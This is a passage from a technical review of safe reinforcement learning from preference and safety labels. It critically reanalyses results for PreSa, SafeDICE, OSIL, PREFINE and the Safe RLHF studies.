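| | all 9 | 0.32; 0.51 | 0.37; 1.25 |

In every comparison, the baseline earned more reward than PreSa but exceeded the cost limit. PreSa's average costs are within the limit except over all 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The selected tasks, which Gong and colleagues call representative, make PreSa look better because they leave out the four tasks on which its cost was highest: Hopper velocity (5.89), HalfCheetah velocity (4.11), Bullet's circling ant (3.78) and one of the car circle tasks (2.86). The printed average of 0.78 also looks like an error, since the ten costs behind it average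 0.89.

Even among the selected tasks, PreSa exceeded the cost limit on three: the Swimmer velocity task (cost 1.96) and both levels of the car's button task (1.87 and 1.27). The baseline's cost on the easier button level was 3.96. Across all 38 tasks, PreSa stayed within the limit on 31 and the baseline on 12.

An average over thresholds can hide a violation. On Bullet's circling drone task, PreSa's normalised cost was 1.34 at a threshold of 10, 0.55 at 20 and 0.29 at 40, and the average of 0.72 counts as safe. Multiplying each normalised cost by its threshold gives actual costs of about 13, 11 and 12. The actual cost hardly changed with the threshold, probably because the labels hardly changed either. Raising the threshold from 10 to 40 increased the number of safe segments only from 4,625 to 5,739 out of 20,000.

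PreSa doesn't need all 10,000 pairs. Over the eight Bullet tasks, its average cost fell from 2.01 with 100 pairs to 1.09 with 500 and 0.84 with 2,000, while its reward barely changed.

Gong and colleagues' method is sensitive to its settings. They varied four of them on the Bullet tasks, one at a time: the two constants that scale the scores, the required probability q, and the relative weight of safe and unsafe segments. All 13 alternatives to their chosen values gave an average cost over the limit, from 1.19 to 2.83. The weights matter most. In the Bullet tasks the unsafe segments together count ten times as much as the safe ones, and removing the weighting raised the average cost on four tasks from 0.29 to 3.72. Gong and colleagues describe the method as generally performing well across settings, which is hard to reconcile with these results. A user with only a fixed dataset couldn't compare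 settings this way, because measuring the cost requires running the trained policy.

### What the comparison leaves open

PreSa and its main baseline differ in both their labels and their learning algorithm, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to the labels. PreSa uses only safety labels, while the baseline's cost model evidently also learns from cost comparisons, since Gong and colleagues tested a version without them. Without these comparisons, the baseline's cost fell from 1.65 to 1.52 for the running ball and rose from 0.87 to 1.19 for the circling drone. PreSa also trains the policy directly instead of through fitted models.

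The other methods in the experiment allow some cleaner comparisons. These averages cover all the tasks in each suite.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet Safety Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with true rewards and costs | 0.54; 1.06 | 0.68; 1.04 | 0.42; 0.80 |
| CDT with learned models (adapted Safe RLHF) | 0.32; 1.70 | 0.59; 1.49 | 0.37; 1.25 |
| Copying safe trajectories | 0.34; 0.75 | 0.52; 0.82 | 0.18; 0.58 |
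| Copying safe segments | 0.38; 1.34 | 0.53; 2.11 | 0.10; 0.17 |

The first two rows use the same algorithm. Replacing the true values with models fitted to labels lowered the reward and raised the cost in every suite, so the fitted models did not capture all the information in the simulator's totals.

The last two rows both use behaviour cloning, once on whole trajectories under the threshold and once on segments under the scaled threshold. In two suites, copying safe segments led to much higher cost than copying safe trajectories, even though the scaled threshold is stricter. A likely reason is that an unsafe trajectory contains many safe segments, including the fast approach just before the robot enters a hazard, and the policy copies that approach. This explanation is tentative, because the amount of data also differs and copying segments led to lower cost in MetaDrive.

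Copying safe trajectories is also competitive with PreSa. It stayed within the limit on 31 of the 38 tasks, the same number as PreSa, and earned more reward in two of the three suites. Gong and colleagues list it among the methods with access to true rewards and costs, but it needs only one safety label per trajectory. For an average DSRL task, that is about 2,000 labels, compared with 20,000 safety labels and 10,000 preferences for PreSa. However, someone has to judge a whole episode for each label.

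PreSa's loss assumes that preference labels reflect regret, but the labels in this experiment rank pairs by return. The experiment cannot show whether this mismatch helped or hurt, because nobody labelled the same pairs by both return and regret.

### One mark for "safe and preferred"

Gong and colleagues also tested a baseline, Binary Alignment, that merges the two kinds of label. It marks a segment +1 if the segment is safe and wins its comparison on return, and −1 otherwise. The policy trains on these marks alone, using the safety part of PreSa's loss.

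The four trajectories from the earlier example show what information the merged mark loses. At a threshold of 20, trajectories 2 and 3 are safe. Ranked from highest return to lowest, the order is 1, 4, 2, 3. The six pairs give twelve marks, and the only positive one goes to trajectory 2 when it is compared with trajectory 3. Trajectory 2 gets −1 in its other two pairs because trajectories 1 and 4, which are unsafe, have higher returns. Trajectory 3, the safest of the four, gets −1 in all three of its pairs, and so does trajectory 1, which spends 40 steps in hazards.

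Positive marks become rare when cost and return rise together. In the ball-running data at a threshold of 10, about 20% of the segments are safe. If return were unrelated to safety, about 2,000 of the 20,000 marks would be positive. If an unsafe segment always earned more than a safe one, only pairs of two safe segments could produce positive marks, and there would be about 400.

The resulting policies earned little reward, averaging 0.03 in Safety-Gymnasium, 0.23 in Bullet Safety Gym and zero in MetaDrive, where zero is about the worst return in the dataset. The running car, at 0.94, raised the Bullet average considerably. Gong and colleagues explain that the positive segments are safe but often have low reward, since each only had to be better than an even weaker segment. The policies weren't reliably safe either, with average costs of 1.22 in Safety-Gymnasium and 1.27 in Bullet Safety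 Gym.

Binary Alignment improved when a tenth of the safety labels were reversed, although wrong labels should make a method worse. For the running ball, its cost fell from 4.79 to 0.04, though its reward also fell, from 0.31 to 0.20. For the circling drone, its reward rose from −0.23 to 0.51 and its cost fell slightly, to 1.33. With 30% of the safety labels reversed, Binary Alignment stayed within the cost limit on three of four tasks, PreSa on two, the adapted Safe RLHF on one, and copying safe segments on none. Gong and colleagues write that PreSa consistently outperforms the baselines under this noise, but their results for the running drone contradict this. There, Binary Alignment got a higher reward than PreSa at a similar or lower cost in most of the noisy runs, and stayed safe in all of them.

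One possible explanation is that the errors turn some unsafe winners into positive examples, which gives the method more behaviour to copy. If so, a shortage of positive examples partly explains its poor performance with correct labels, and a method designed to handle that shortage might make better use of merged marks.

### Marking a whole set at once

In the remaining methods, a researcher sorts the log once, marks a small set of trajectories as behaviour to avoid, and treats every member of that set alike, rather than comparing individual pairs by their totals. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives dashcam records from crashed cars as an example of a real source of such trajectories.

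Their method, SafeDICE, starts from a small avoided set and a large unlabelled log. They assume that the log mixes good and bad behaviour in an unknown proportion, so that

log = (1 − m) × good + m × avoided,

where each term describes how often the agent takes each action in each state, and m is the share of bad behaviour. If m were known, subtraction would recover the good behaviour. SafeDICE sets m as high as possible without making any frequency negative. Suppose good behaviour spends 80% of its steps on open floor, 18% near a hazard and 2% inside one, and makes up 70% of the log.

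| Steps | Avoided set | Unlabelled log | Estimate of good behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 50% | 71% | 83% |
| Near a hazard | 30% | 21.6% | 17% |
| Inside a hazard | 20% | 7.4% | 0% |

The steps inside hazards run out first, at m = 7.4/20, or 0.37, instead of the true 0.30. The estimate is close, and Jang and colleagues prove that it always is when good behaviour almost never does something that bad behaviour often does. It also removes hazard contact altogether, although the good trajectories had a little. SafeDICE then trains the policy to copy the log, giving each recorded action a weight equal to its estimated frequency divided by its frequency in the log. Here that is 1.17 on open floor, 0.77 near a hazard and 0 inside one. (The full method also makes sure that some policy could produce the estimated frequencies.)

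None of this uses the threshold. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) raises the more serious objection that real logs don't split into good and bad. A log usually also holds trajectories of middling cost, and subtracting the worst behaviour doesn't remove them.

Their method, OSIL, allows any mixture. For each of six DSRL tasks, they built a "union" set from all trajectories with more than half the top reward, whatever their cost. They formed the avoided set by drawing 50 trajectories at random from those that also ranked in the top 30% for cost, and deleted all reward and cost values. OSIL then fits a cost model with the Bradley–Terry formula, always labelling the avoided trajectory as costlier.

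OSIL compares five-step segments rather than whole episodes. On the harder Point circle task, the union set has 673 trajectories, so marking 50 trajectories as ones to avoid gives 33,650 trajectory comparisons. Some of these labels are wrong because the union set also contains high-cost trajectories. Burnwal and colleagues rely on the avoided set being worse on average. Another term in the loss gives neighbouring steps similar internal representations, and removing it raised the cost on every task except Swimmer.

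OSIL trains its policy to imitate the union set while penalizing predicted cost. Burnwal and colleagues derive this from a constrained problem with a cost limit, but the loss they use omits the limit. The weight on cost depends on how the policy's predicted cost at the start of an episode compares with that of the logged actions. The weight rises to 2.7 times its base value if the policy's predicted cost is higher by 1, and falls to 0.37 times if it is lower by 1. OSIL thus pushes cost below that of the log without aiming for a specific threshold.

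In experiments by Burnwal and colleagues with five seeds, OSIL had the lowest overall cost, lower than the best baseline's by a factor of nearly 2.8, and kept a competitive return. SafeDICE did about as well as simply imitating the union set on most tasks. Costs are measured on a scale where 0 is the cost of CDT trained with the true values and 1 is the highest cost of an episode. A score near 0 doesn't guarantee safety, since CDT exceeded the limit on all three of the navigation tasks used here (1.05, 1.12 and 1.68) in tests by Gong and colleagues.

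Another experiment replaced OSIL's learned cost with the true cost and left the algorithm unchanged. The results were almost the same on the three velocity tasks, but the true cost did better on the circle task. On Goal and Button, the learned cost produced policies that looked safe but earned less reward, which suggests that the model had assigned a cost to some harmless behaviour.

### Fine-tuning a policy that ignores cost

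*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that already earns a high reward at a high cost, and uses two sets of labeled trajectories to make it safer. For each threshold, the logged trajectories are split into safe and unsafe ones. The preferred set contains 100 trajectories from the safe ones with the highest rewards, and the set to avoid contains 20 of the unsafe ones. On the Ant velocity task, the average cost is 26 in the preferred set and 225 in the set to avoid. The labels reflect return as well as cost, because a safe trajectory with a low reward can't enter the preferred set.

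PREFINE doesn't compare the two sets with each other, since they rarely pass through exactly the same states. At each state in a preferred trajectory, it samples an action from the current policy and labels the recorded action as better. At each state in an avoided trajectory, it labels the sampled action as better. The loss for a better action a⁺ and a worse action a⁻ is

−log σ(β × [log(π(a⁺)/π_ref(a⁺)) − log(π(a⁻)/π_ref(a⁻))]),

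which comes from direct preference optimisation, a method for fine-tuning language models. For preferred trajectories, another term, −λ log π(a⁺), makes the policy copy the recorded action.

Nobody checks whether the sampled action really is better or worse than the recorded one. Verma and colleagues report that the share of comparisons with mismatched labels falls from about 70% at the start to 62% on HalfCheetah, and from 54% to 38% on Walker2d, and they treat the mismatches as noise. These figures are hard to interpret because they define a mismatch as a case where one of the recorded and sampled behaviours is safe and the other is not, which would also describe a correct comparison.

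Most of the effect of fine-tuning probably comes from the copying term. When fine-tuning begins, its pull towards a recorded action is 64 times as strong as the comparison's with the Safety-Gymnasium settings (β = 0.05, λ = 1.6), and 10 times as strong with the Bullet settings. Removing the copying term lowered cost further, but the return collapsed.

On 12 DSRL tasks, PREFINE met the limit on all but one, Bullet's circling car (1.23). SafeDICE met it on 10 and had a lower average return, 0.54 against PREFINE's 0.65. SafeDICE did much better here than in the experiments by Burnwal and colleagues, perhaps because Verma and colleagues built their data from two well-separated groups, as SafeDICE assumes. PREFINE finished in about an hour and a half, while SafeDICE took more than ten hours.

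The PREFINE paper says its method keeps the original policy's performance, but average reward over the 12 tasks fell by about a quarter, from 0.87 to 0.65, and only the ant kept all of its reward. The paper's behaviour-cloning baseline also looks too weak. It copies the preferred trajectories, yet its cost was 4.23 on Ant velocity and 3.21 on Walker2d, while Gong and colleagues got 0.29 and 0.04 on the same tasks by copying safe trajectories. The baseline had only 100 trajectories, which may explain part of the difference. The two papers also use different thresholds, so their normalised costs aren't strictly comparable.

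### When the costly trajectories earn the most

A set-level mark doesn't show why a trajectory is in the avoided set. OSIL's labels always rank the avoided piece as higher in cost, so its cost model learns which steps are more common in the avoided set than in the union set. On the Goal task, the average costs are 84 and 39. If each hazard step costs 1 and an episode has 1,000 steps, hazard steps make up 8.4% of the avoided set and 3.9% of the union set. A model that compared single steps, and could distinguish only hazard steps from the rest, would assign hazard steps a cost 0.81 higher, which is the logarithm of the odds ratio. If 60% of the avoided steps and 50% of the union steps are fast, the same formula gives 0.41 for a model that could distinguish only fast steps from slow ones. That model would add half as much cost for speed as the first adds for a hazard, even where speed is harmless.

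The avoided set had the higher average return in all six of OSIL's tasks. The gap was largest on Walker2d, at 4,007 against 2,810. This does little harm in the velocity tasks, because the cost comes from speed. Speed and cost are separate on Goal and Button, the tasks where using the learned cost instead of the true cost reduced reward.

Burnwal and colleagues tested the opposite case on two tasks. The avoided set contained high-cost, low-reward trajectories, and the union set also included low-reward trajectories. Every method failed to learn a safe policy. The researchers explain that an agent can earn little reward in many ways, such as standing still or circling, and that 50 trajectories cover too few of them. The odds-ratio formula suggests a further reason. If the avoided trajectories stand out for their poor performance, the model will penalise poor performance, and the policy will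 keep copying high-return behaviour even when it is hazardous.

Verma and colleagues report the average return of both sets, so we can compare their results with the overlap between cost and return. The table covers half of their tasks, including all four in which the avoided set had the higher average return.

| Task | Return, preferred set | Return, avoided set | Reward before and after | Cost before and after |
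|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball running | 276 | 1,022 | 0.95; 0.41 | 3.88; 0.41 |
| Drone running | 387 | 481 | 0.84; 0.57 | 6.77; 0.42 |
| Ant velocity | 2,485 | 2,668 | 0.93; 0.93 | 8.04; 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah velocity | 2,416 | 2,418 | 0.99; 0.86 | 8.01; 0.15 |
| Hopper velocity | 1,617 | 1,157 | 0.93; 0.66 | 8.24; 0.33 |
| Car circling | 361 | 260 | 0.97; 0.54 | 4.58; 1.23 |

The running ball has by far the largest gap in return and lost the most reward. But the circling car lost almost as much, although its preferred trajectories earned more than the avoided ones, so the overlap isn't the only cause. The ball may have to give up that much reward, by running more slowly, to keep to the limit. In tests by Gong and colleagues, CDT was trained on the true rewards and costs, yet it earned only 0.39 on that task and still went slightly over their stricter limits.

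## Evidence from human labels

In nearly all the experiments described so far, a program produced the labels by applying a rule to known totals. People may use a different rule. They may also judge differently when a researcher asks about performance and safety separately instead of asking which behaviour is better overall.

### Do people rank by return?

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared two explanations of how a person chooses between segments a and b. The return model is the Bradley–Terry formula with the true returns. The regret model replaces return with regret, so the segment with less regret is more likely to win:

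P(a ≻ b) = σ(regret(b) − regret(a)).

Without randomness, the regret of a segment is

regret(a) = V(first state) − [R(a) + V(last state)],

where V is again the best return still obtainable from a state. Regret is zero when every action in the segment was optimal and positive otherwise.

The participants judged a delivery van's movements on a 10 × 10 grid. The reward is +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. Each step gives −1 on plain road and −2 on brick. Some cells also contain a coin, which adds 1, or a roadblock, which subtracts 1.

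Suppose the van is ten steps of plain road from the destination. The best return from there is 41, from nine steps at −1 each and 50 on the tenth. In one segment, the van drives three steps towards the destination, for a return of −3 and a regret of 0. In another, it drives three steps away and ends on a coin, for a return of −2. The best return from that cell is 38, so the regret is 41 − (−2 + 38), or 5. The return model gives a probability of 0.27 that a person prefers the first segment, and the regret model gives 0.99.

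Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The participants read the rules, with rewards expressed in dollars, and drove the van on practice maps and on the real one. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". After removing the "can't tell" answers and the people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

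They scaled the reward separately for each model, to allow for inconsistent answers, and measured how well each model predicted answers held back from the fitting. The average loss was 0.62 for return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50% every time. The regret model typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 57%, and the return model about 54%. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well, partly because neither allows for ties, so every "same" answer adds at least 0.69 to the loss.

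A more direct test used only pairs of segments with the same difference in return. Participants still tended to prefer the segment that had improved the van's position more, with a correlation of at least 0.3, so something besides return influenced their choices.

The choice of model mattered most when there were few labels. Knox and colleagues divided the preferences into groups, learned a reward from each group, and computed the best policy for that reward. With about 180 or more preferences per group, both models always led to nearly optimal driving. With 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often than the return model. The researchers had collected a second batch of pairs specifically to improve the return model's results, and without that batch it produced policies worse than random driving.

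The set-up probably favoured the regret model. Participants had learned to maximise the money from a whole delivery and could see where the van was heading, whereas someone who watches two seconds of an unfamiliar robot may have little idea which positions are good. But the researchers had designed the map so that the best action was usually hard to identify, which works against the regret model because it assumes people recognise that action. The task had only one map and one reward, with no separate safety cost.

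### What regret means for computed labels

In a deterministic environment, the two models agree when both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, because the starting values cancel and no reward remains to be earned. Ranking complete trajectories by return is therefore compatible with either model of human judgement, as long as the trajectories start in the same state. In Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks they often don't, because the layout changes from episode to episode. A robot with a clear path to the goal has a high V at the start, and regret would correct for this advantage, which ranking by return rewards.

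Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with short segments using two cars. One is speeding towards a wall but hasn't yet hit it, and the other scrapes a wall while escaping a crash. Ranking by return places the car about to crash first, as would counting contacts with the wall. Ranking by regret places the car that escaped first. They expect readers to agree with the ranking by regret, which seems right, though they don't present the example as a test.

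For cost, the equivalent of regret would be C(segment) + W(last state) − W(first state), where W is the lowest future cost still achievable. This measure would break some ties between segments with no cost, since it would rank a segment that makes a collision unavoidable below one that doesn't. But many near misses would remain tied, because if the car could still have braked, W and the regret are zero throughout, however close the car came to the wall. A person who dislikes the near miss itself would disagree with both the cost rule and the regret rule.

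A constraint also makes regret in reward ambiguous. A robot that goes around a hazard has positive regret if V is the best return available when hazards are ignored, but may have none if V is the best return within the cost limit. The delivery task had no cost limit, so the experiment doesn't show which standard people would apply if asked about progress alone.

Regret labels have a theoretical advantage when outcomes are random. Suppose a safe action always earns 0 and a risky one either wins a prize or loses 10, with equal probability. The risky action is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. An oracle that ranks by return gives the same labels in both cases, with winning first, the safe outcome second and losing last. An oracle that ranks by regret compares the actions' expected returns, so it prefers both risky outcomes to the safe one when the prize is 11 and the safe one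 to both when it is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret labels always identify the optimal policies, even without noise. That is enough when the agent only has to maximise one reward. To check a cost limit, a researcher also needs a policy's average cost, which the optimal actions alone don't provide.

Learning from regret is harder in practice because V depends on the reward that the model is still learning. Knox and colleagues approximated V using a set of policies prepared in advance, which is feasible on a small grid. Contrastive preference learning (CPL), a later method, avoids calculating V by expressing regret in terms of the policy's action probabilities. PreSa's preference loss comes from CPL, and Gong and colleagues tested both methods on labels from people.

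### One question or two about driving

Gong and colleagues used two tasks in a highway simulator, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. In both, the car has to reach its destination as fast as possible without a collision. To get varied driving, they trained policies under different cost functions, saved each policy at several stages of training, and drew pairs of segments from the driving these policies produced.

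For each pair of segments, people chose the one that did the task better, marked each as safe or unsafe, and chose the better one overall, considering both performance and safety. They went through the data separately for each kind of label, in a new random order each time, so that one answer was less likely to influence the next. They used their own judgement, rather than a cost threshold, to decide what counted as unsafe.

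PreSa used the task preferences and the safety marks, and trained the policy directly under a constraint on its fit to the safety labels. CPL used only the overall preferences. The adapted version of Safe RLHF fitted reward and cost models. People then judged the trained policies' driving without knowing which method had produced each policy.

| | Overall preference (CPL) | Separate labels (PreSa) | Adapted Safe RLHF |
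|---|---|---|---|
| Safe driving, intersection | 80% | 87% | 70% |
| Safe driving, U-turn | 73% | 83% | 55% |
| Safe driving, average | 77% | 85% | 63% |
| Task completion, relative to PreSa | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

PreSa had the best result in every row, but the study was small, with 10 trajectories per method over three random seeds. If that means 30 trajectories for each task, PreSa drove safely in 51 of 60 and CPL in 46, a difference that could easily be chance. The 55% for the U-turn isn't a possible share of 30, so that figure must be based on a different count or be an error. The gap between PreSa and the adapted Safe RLHF is harder to explain by chance, but both methods had separate feedback on performance and safety, so comparing them gives little evidence about how many questions to ask.

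PreSa also differs from CPL in its algorithm. It adds a safety constraint to the kind of loss that CPL uses, so its advantage could come from the constraint, the separate questions or both. PreSa also received more information, since each pair gave it one preference and two safety marks but gave CPL only one preference. The experiment doesn't test whether PreSa still does better when CPL gets three times as many pairs, which would matter to a researcher with a fixed budget. Gong and colleagues also didn't train CPL on the task preferences alone, which would have shown how much the overall question contributed to safety.

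According to the human judges, even the best policies drove safely in only about 85% of trajectories. With computed labels, a researcher can compare such a result with the threshold that produced the labels. Here there was no stated limit, so it isn't clear whether 85% meets the standard the labellers had in mind.

### Two judgements of the same answer

Larger experiments with human labels have used language models. The prompt is the starting state, and the whole response is a single action that ends the episode. The return and regret models coincide when comparing two responses to the same prompt, because both responses have the same starting state and there are no later states to value. Trajectories also don't need to be cut into segments, so these experiments give clearer evidence about the number of questions to ask labelers, but they don't involve the sequential decisions required in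 driving or navigation.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2024), an influential early example, replaced reward with helpfulness and cost with harmfulness. Workers first marked each response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, if a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan may be labeled more helpful and a refusal less harmful.

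The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The cost model learns from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety marks together. Let h be the more harmful response in a pair and l the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for a response marked harmful and −1 for one marked harmless. The loss for the pair is

−log σ(Ĉ(h) − Ĉ(l)) − log σ(s_h Ĉ(h)) − log σ(s_l Ĉ(l)).

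The first term orders the two responses by estimated cost, and the other two push the estimates for harmful responses above zero and those for harmless responses below it. If h is harmful with an estimated cost of 2, and l is harmless with an estimated cost of −1, the three terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31. Li and colleagues later modified this combination of comparisons and safety labels with their dead zone.

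Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Because that is hard to enforce, they used a Lagrange multiplier to limit the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin. A limit on the average allows harmless responses to offset harmful ones.

They also asked workers for a single overall preference on responses from the first round. Workers agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, but on only 61.7% of overall ones. When researchers checked a tenth of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the helpfulness and safety judgements but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

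These agreement rates suggest that human labels are much noisier than those in most simulations. If every pair has a right answer and each worker errs independently at a constant rate, the error rates would be about 19% for helpfulness, 21% for safety and 26% for the overall preference, compared with 10% for the mistake teacher of Lee and colleagues. At a similar error rate, with 20% of the computed preferences reversed, PreSa lost more than half its reward on the circling drone.

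Some of the disagreement is probably not error. Two careful workers can rank helpfulness and harm identically and still give different overall answers because one cares more about harm. Asking about helpfulness and harm separately removes that source of disagreement. The researcher then decides how much helpfulness a reduction in harm is worth, and can at least state that decision openly.

Dai and colleagues also trained a model on the overall preferences with the standard, unconstrained method. It became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. As in the driving study, the two methods differed in both the number of questions and the training algorithm.

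Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of responses that workers flagged as harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. The starting model was Alpaca-7B, which is small and old by current standards and had hardly any safety training. From the second round, researchers also attacked the model with hostile prompts and added the successful attacks to the data, so the drop can't be attributed to the constraint alone. Human judges and GPT-4 both rated the final model more helpful than Alpaca-7B, but the gain on a chess-style Elo scale was 364 points in the human ratings and 245 in GPT-4's.

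The cost model predicted safety marks better than it predicted comparisons. On balanced data from all three rounds, it classified 85.8% of responses correctly as safe or unsafe, but ordered only 70.4% of pairs correctly by harm. The comparisons still helped. Harmlessness improved significantly less when Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with an ordinary safety classifier, which learns from the marks alone. Removing the cost comparisons from the adapted Safe RLHF had given mixed results in the offline experiments with computed labels.

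### Fixed weights in place of the constraint

Dai and colleagues tested the constraint separately from the labels by training on R̂ − wĈ with a fixed weight w, using the same learned reward and cost models. They call this method reward shaping. This comparison isolates the effect of the constraint better than the comparisons between single and separate questions do, because both methods use the same human labels. They tried seven weights and measured how often each trained model beat Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and on harmlessness.

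| Weight on cost | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.5 | gained helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness |
| 1 and 2 | improved both, but less than Safe RLHF |
| 5, 10 and 100 | gained harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness |

Theory predicts the results at the extremes, but the result for weights 1 and 2 is more surprising. With any positive weight, a policy that maximises the weighted score can't be worse than another policy on both reward and cost, because the other policy would then have a higher weighted score. If Safe RLHF really was better on both, the models with weights 1 and 2 did not maximise the weighted score, or the judges' verdicts differed from the learned scores. Both are likely with a large network and imperfect reward and cost models.

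The ablation therefore supports the practical claim that adjusting the multiplier during training worked better than any of these seven fixed weights. But it tested no weights between 2 and 5, and a better one might lie in that wide gap. The useful range also depends on the units of the two fitted models, so a weight of 2 here has no particular meaning for another pair of models, let alone for counts of steps in a hazard.

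### Two kinds of preference in one dataset

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger dataset from some of the same researchers, which makes it easier to repeat the comparison between asking annotators one question and asking them two. It contains 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels and 166,800 preferences. Some preferences judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, while others weigh several criteria in a single judgement. More than 28 annotators worked with an AI system, so the labels aren't purely human. The researchers combined the two because doing so made the labels more consistent.

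They trained three generations of Alpaca models on each kind of preference. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the trained model beat its starting version.

| Model | Helpfulness: single | Helpfulness: separate | Harmlessness: single | Harmlessness: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3 | 87.4 | 88.6 | 94.0 |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 86.8 | 92.5 |

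Separate preferences did better in all six comparisons. The gain in helpfulness was between 3 and 6 points. The gain in harmlessness was more than 5 points on two models but only 0.4 on Alpaca1, so Ji and colleagues' claim that separate preferences significantly outperformed single ones is too strong for that case. They also used ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback for the single preferences and Safe RLHF for the separate ones, so the result again supports a combination of labels and algorithm, not the labels alone.

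Single preferences look better here than they did in the earlier experiment, where they improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF. The studies differ in their models, prompts and annotation process, so the reason isn't certain. One possible reason is that the newer annotators had clearer instructions on how to weigh harm in an overall judgement. If so, the weakness of asking a single question is partly due to how the question is worded.

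Because the dataset has both kinds of preference for the same answers, researchers could also use it to test which rule people follow when they give an overall judgement. They could look at pairs in which the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one. Under threshold-first ranking, the more helpful answer should win when both are safe, and the less harmful answer should win otherwise. Under weighted ranking, a large enough gain in helpfulness should sometimes outweigh a small increase in harm, even when only one answer is safe. This would test the computed rules more directly than another comparison of trained models.

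The annotators also graded unsafe answers as minor, moderate or severe. Such grades supply some of the information that yes-or-no labels lack. Ji and colleagues used the grades to train a filter for harmful content, which identified the severity correctly 85% of the time. The cost model's loss uses only the safe and unsafe marks. (As printed, it also omits the comparison between the two answers, although the accompanying text describes an extension of the comparison loss, so this is probably a slip.)

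The zero point of their cost model did match the boundary between safe and unsafe answers in people's ratings. On a four-point safety scale where 3 or lower counted as unsafe, a predicted cost of zero fell between ratings 3 and 4. Human safety labels can therefore locate a threshold in the middle of a learned scale, at least for answers like those in the training data. This comparison is not a test of the average cost, which also depends on how far above zero the worst answers lie.

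Li and colleagues argue that a standard Bradley–Terry fit underestimates this average, but their argument relies on one collision leading to others. It doesn't apply directly to language models, because a single response has no later steps in which harm could accumulate. Some responses are still far more harmful than others, so the costs may be heavy-tailed for a different reason.
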